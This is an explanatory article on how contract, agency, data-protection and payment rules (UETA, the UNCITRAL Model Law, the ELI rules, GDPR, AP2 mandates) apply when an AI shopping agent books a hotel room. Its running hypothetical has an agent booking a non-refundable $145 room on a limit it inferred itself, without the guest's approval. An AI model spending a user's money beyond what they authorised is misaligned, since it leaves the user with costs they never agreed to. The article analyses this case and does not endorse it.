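People can show consent through conduct as well as words. American commercial law uses the term "course of dealing" for earlier transactions between the same parties that give them a shared basis for interpreting each other's behaviour. If an assistant has booked four rooms at around $145 and the guest has knowingly paid for each without complaint, the assistant has good reason to think a fifth at about that price is fine.

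The receipts behind the agent's estimate, by contrast, record deals between the guest and various hotels, most likely with no agent involved. A guest who chose a $125 room told that hotel they would take it, but did not tell an assistant to choose the next one.

When estimating what the guest would pay, the agent should exclude purchases it made by itself. Those same purchases are its most relevant evidence that it has authority to buy rooms, provided the guest saw the prices and could have objected. If the guest never looks at the bill, it is unclear whether they agreed to the purchases.

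### Why software isn't a legal agent

Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation can be an agent, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can't consent to act as an agent, and the hotel can't sue it. *AI Agents are not ready* also argues that the threat of liability can't deter a program, and that the two-party structure doesn't fit AI agents because the companies that train, host and build them shape their behaviour along with the user.

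The company that provides the agent could be a legal agent, since a company counts as a person in law. But it would have to agree to act on the guest's behalf, and selling someone a tool isn't the same as agreeing to represent them.

Treating software as a tool tends to help the hotel, because a booking made with a tool looks more like the guest's own act. With a human assistant, the guest can sometimes escape the deal because the assistant lacked authority. Businesses can also be held responsible for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong information about fares.

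*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer science has paid too little attention to third parties who deal with an agent. Here the third party is the hotel, which may have turned away another customer because it thought the room was sold.

### American rules on electronic agents

The main American statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that states can adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, protects such contracts as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind.

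The guest therefore can't cancel the booking just because no human checked it. But Section 14 doesn't settle whether $145 was within the guest's instructions, because it leaves the contract's terms to other law.

Section 10 deals with errors. A guest who types 11 nights instead of 1 on the hotel's website can cancel if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they tell the hotel promptly, they follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and they haven't benefited from the booking. The hotel can't remove this right in its terms.

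This rule covers an individual's error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. In the $145 booking, the error came from the software the guest was using, so section 10 probably doesn't help the guest. Section 10 leaves other cases to the ordinary law of mistake, under which one side's mistake usually cancels a contract only if the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be grossly unfair. The guest would have a much better case at $1,450 than at $145, which nobody at the hotel would find odd.

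If the hotel also uses software, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that algorithms had made at about 250 times the market price. It examined what the programmer knew and rejected the argument that the trades could be cancelled for mistake.

### International model rules

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. In December 2024, the General Assembly recommended that states consider it when they write or revise their electronic commerce laws. The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

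Under article 7, if the parties haven't agreed on a procedure, an automated system's action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A guest whose limit was inferred could argue that the provider controlled the settings, because its software chose the limit. But the guest put the agent to work and would get the room, so the action would probably still belong to the guest.

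Article 8, which states can leave out, prevents the hotel from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

- The guest could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The hotel knew, or should have known, that the guest didn't expect it.

The $145 booking probably fails the second condition, and arguably the first. The Model Law doesn't cover the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system, so any claim against that company depends on other law. It also leaves consumer protection law in place.

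The *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, adopted in 2025 by the independent European Law Institute, offer consumers more protection. They cover both the supply of the assistant and the contracts a consumer makes with its help. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers either to let the consumer confirm or object to a deal, or to let them opt out entirely. Confirmation would have prevented the $145 booking, but a chance to object would have helped only if the guest saw the message in time.

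Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions bind the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. A guest who has never paid more than $125 of their own money has a fair but not overwhelming argument that agreeing to $145 on non-refundable terms is such a departure. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that limits like this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

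These rules aren't law either. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission may base EU rules on the UNCITRAL text. The planned Digital Fairness Act might be an opportunity to add such rules, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) expected a proposal in the last quarter of 2026.

Meanwhile, businesses can put similar rules in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" that a company could disown. Their text is a working draft that the institute hasn't approved, and it is for contracts between businesses, but it shows how much an approved limit matters. Here is how each definition might apply if the hotel guest were a business:

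| An outcome is unexpected if it | Guest had set a $130 limit | Agent inferred $145 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Only if the contract includes the limit | Probably not |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set | Yes | Probably not |

In the last row, a user who set no limit has little to point to. The agent did exactly what its own estimate allowed.

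### Data protection and inferred limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an estimate about an identifiable person as well as to the receipts used to make it. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, preferences or behaviour. Estimating a guest's price limit from their bookings closely fits that definition.

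Profiling is legal if the provider has a valid basis for it, such as consent or the need to perform a contract with the guest. The provider must also tell the guest what it uses their data for. If the guest shared receipts so the agent could prepare an expense report, the provider can't simply reuse them to set price limits. The guest can ask for a copy of the data, including the estimate, and have inaccurate data corrected.

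Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A binding, non-refundable booking arguably has a legal effect. The provider could argue that the guest made the decision by using the agent, and it is unclear which argument would succeed. Even if the article applies, it allows decisions that are necessary for a contract between the guest and the provider, or to which the guest has explicitly consented. The provider must then let the guest obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

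In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that only supplies the price estimate might therefore fall under article 22 too. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person affected by such a decision can get an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. For the hotel guest, a useful explanation would be that the estimate drops from $145 to $137.50 without the employer's room.

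None of this cancels the booking. The guest could claim compensation from the provider if a breach of the GDPR caused their loss, but a wrong estimate isn't automatically a breach.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but California's privacy law counts inferences about a consumer's preferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

### What a payment mandate records

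Payment companies need to prove that a user authorised a purchase their agent made. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through digitally signed mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

If the user is present, they approve the final purchase and price. If they won't be, they approve an "open" mandate containing conditions. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the open one. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines several fields that could limit the guest's spending:

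| Field | What it holds | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| `payment.amount_range` | The most the agent may pay at once, and optionally the least | Up to $145 |
| `payment.budget` | The most it may spend across repeated payments | $600 in total |
| `payment_amount` | The price of the final purchase | $145 |
| `exp` | When the mandate expires | 30 June |

None of these fields records whether the guest typed $145 or the agent proposed it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the shopping agent draft the mandate after working out what the user wants, but doesn't specify how the agent works that out. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, then shows the draft to the user for approval.

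AP2 should have blocked the booking in this section's example because the guest never approved a mandate. But if the agent had filled in $145 and the guest had tapped "approve" without reading it, the mandate would look the same as one the guest had written, and would be good evidence for the hotel in a dispute.

In one version of the design, the guest only approves, and the provider then signs with its own key. A guest who denies having approved anything would need the provider's logs. Those logs should show who proposed the limit, which bookings it came from and whether the guest changed it.

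Checking a price against a maximum also requires seeing the maximum. AP2 sends the open payment mandate to the company that processes the merchant's payments, and allows merchants to process payments themselves. A hotel that processes its own payments could learn that a guest had authorised $145 for a room it sold them at $128. The hotel would learn this too late to change the price of that room, but could use it the next time it negotiates with the guest.

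UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes an extension that adds these checks to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online shopping by agents. The merchant has to sign the price and terms, and the agent's platform has to supply signed proof that the user authorised the purchase. This protects the guest if the hotel changes the price afterwards, but not if the inferred limit was wrong.

### Disputing the charge

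American credit card holders owe at most $50 for unauthorised use of their card. Federal law defines this as use by someone who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, where the cardholder receives no benefit. A guest who gave an agent their card for booking hotels will have trouble showing that a booking was unauthorised, especially if they stayed in the room and so benefited from it.

Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity doesn't help the guest much. It is about whether Perplexity's agent may access Amazon's site to shop for its users, not whether customers have to pay for purchases they didn't want.

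European shoppers can usually return things they bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)* (2011) excludes hotel rooms booked for specific dates, so this right would cover a pair of headphones but not the $145 room. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for overspending alone.

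The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which predates AI shopping agents, might be more useful. It gives a payer eight weeks to ask their bank to refund some payments made through a seller, including card payments. The refund applies only if the payer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected given, among other things, their previous spending pattern. An agent's signature on the final price might count as approval of an exact amount, which would rule out a refund.

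If the rule does apply, the guest could point to their own bookings at $110 and $125. But if they paid for the $140 room with the same card and claimed the money back from their employer, the bank would see that booking too and could make the same mistake as the agent.
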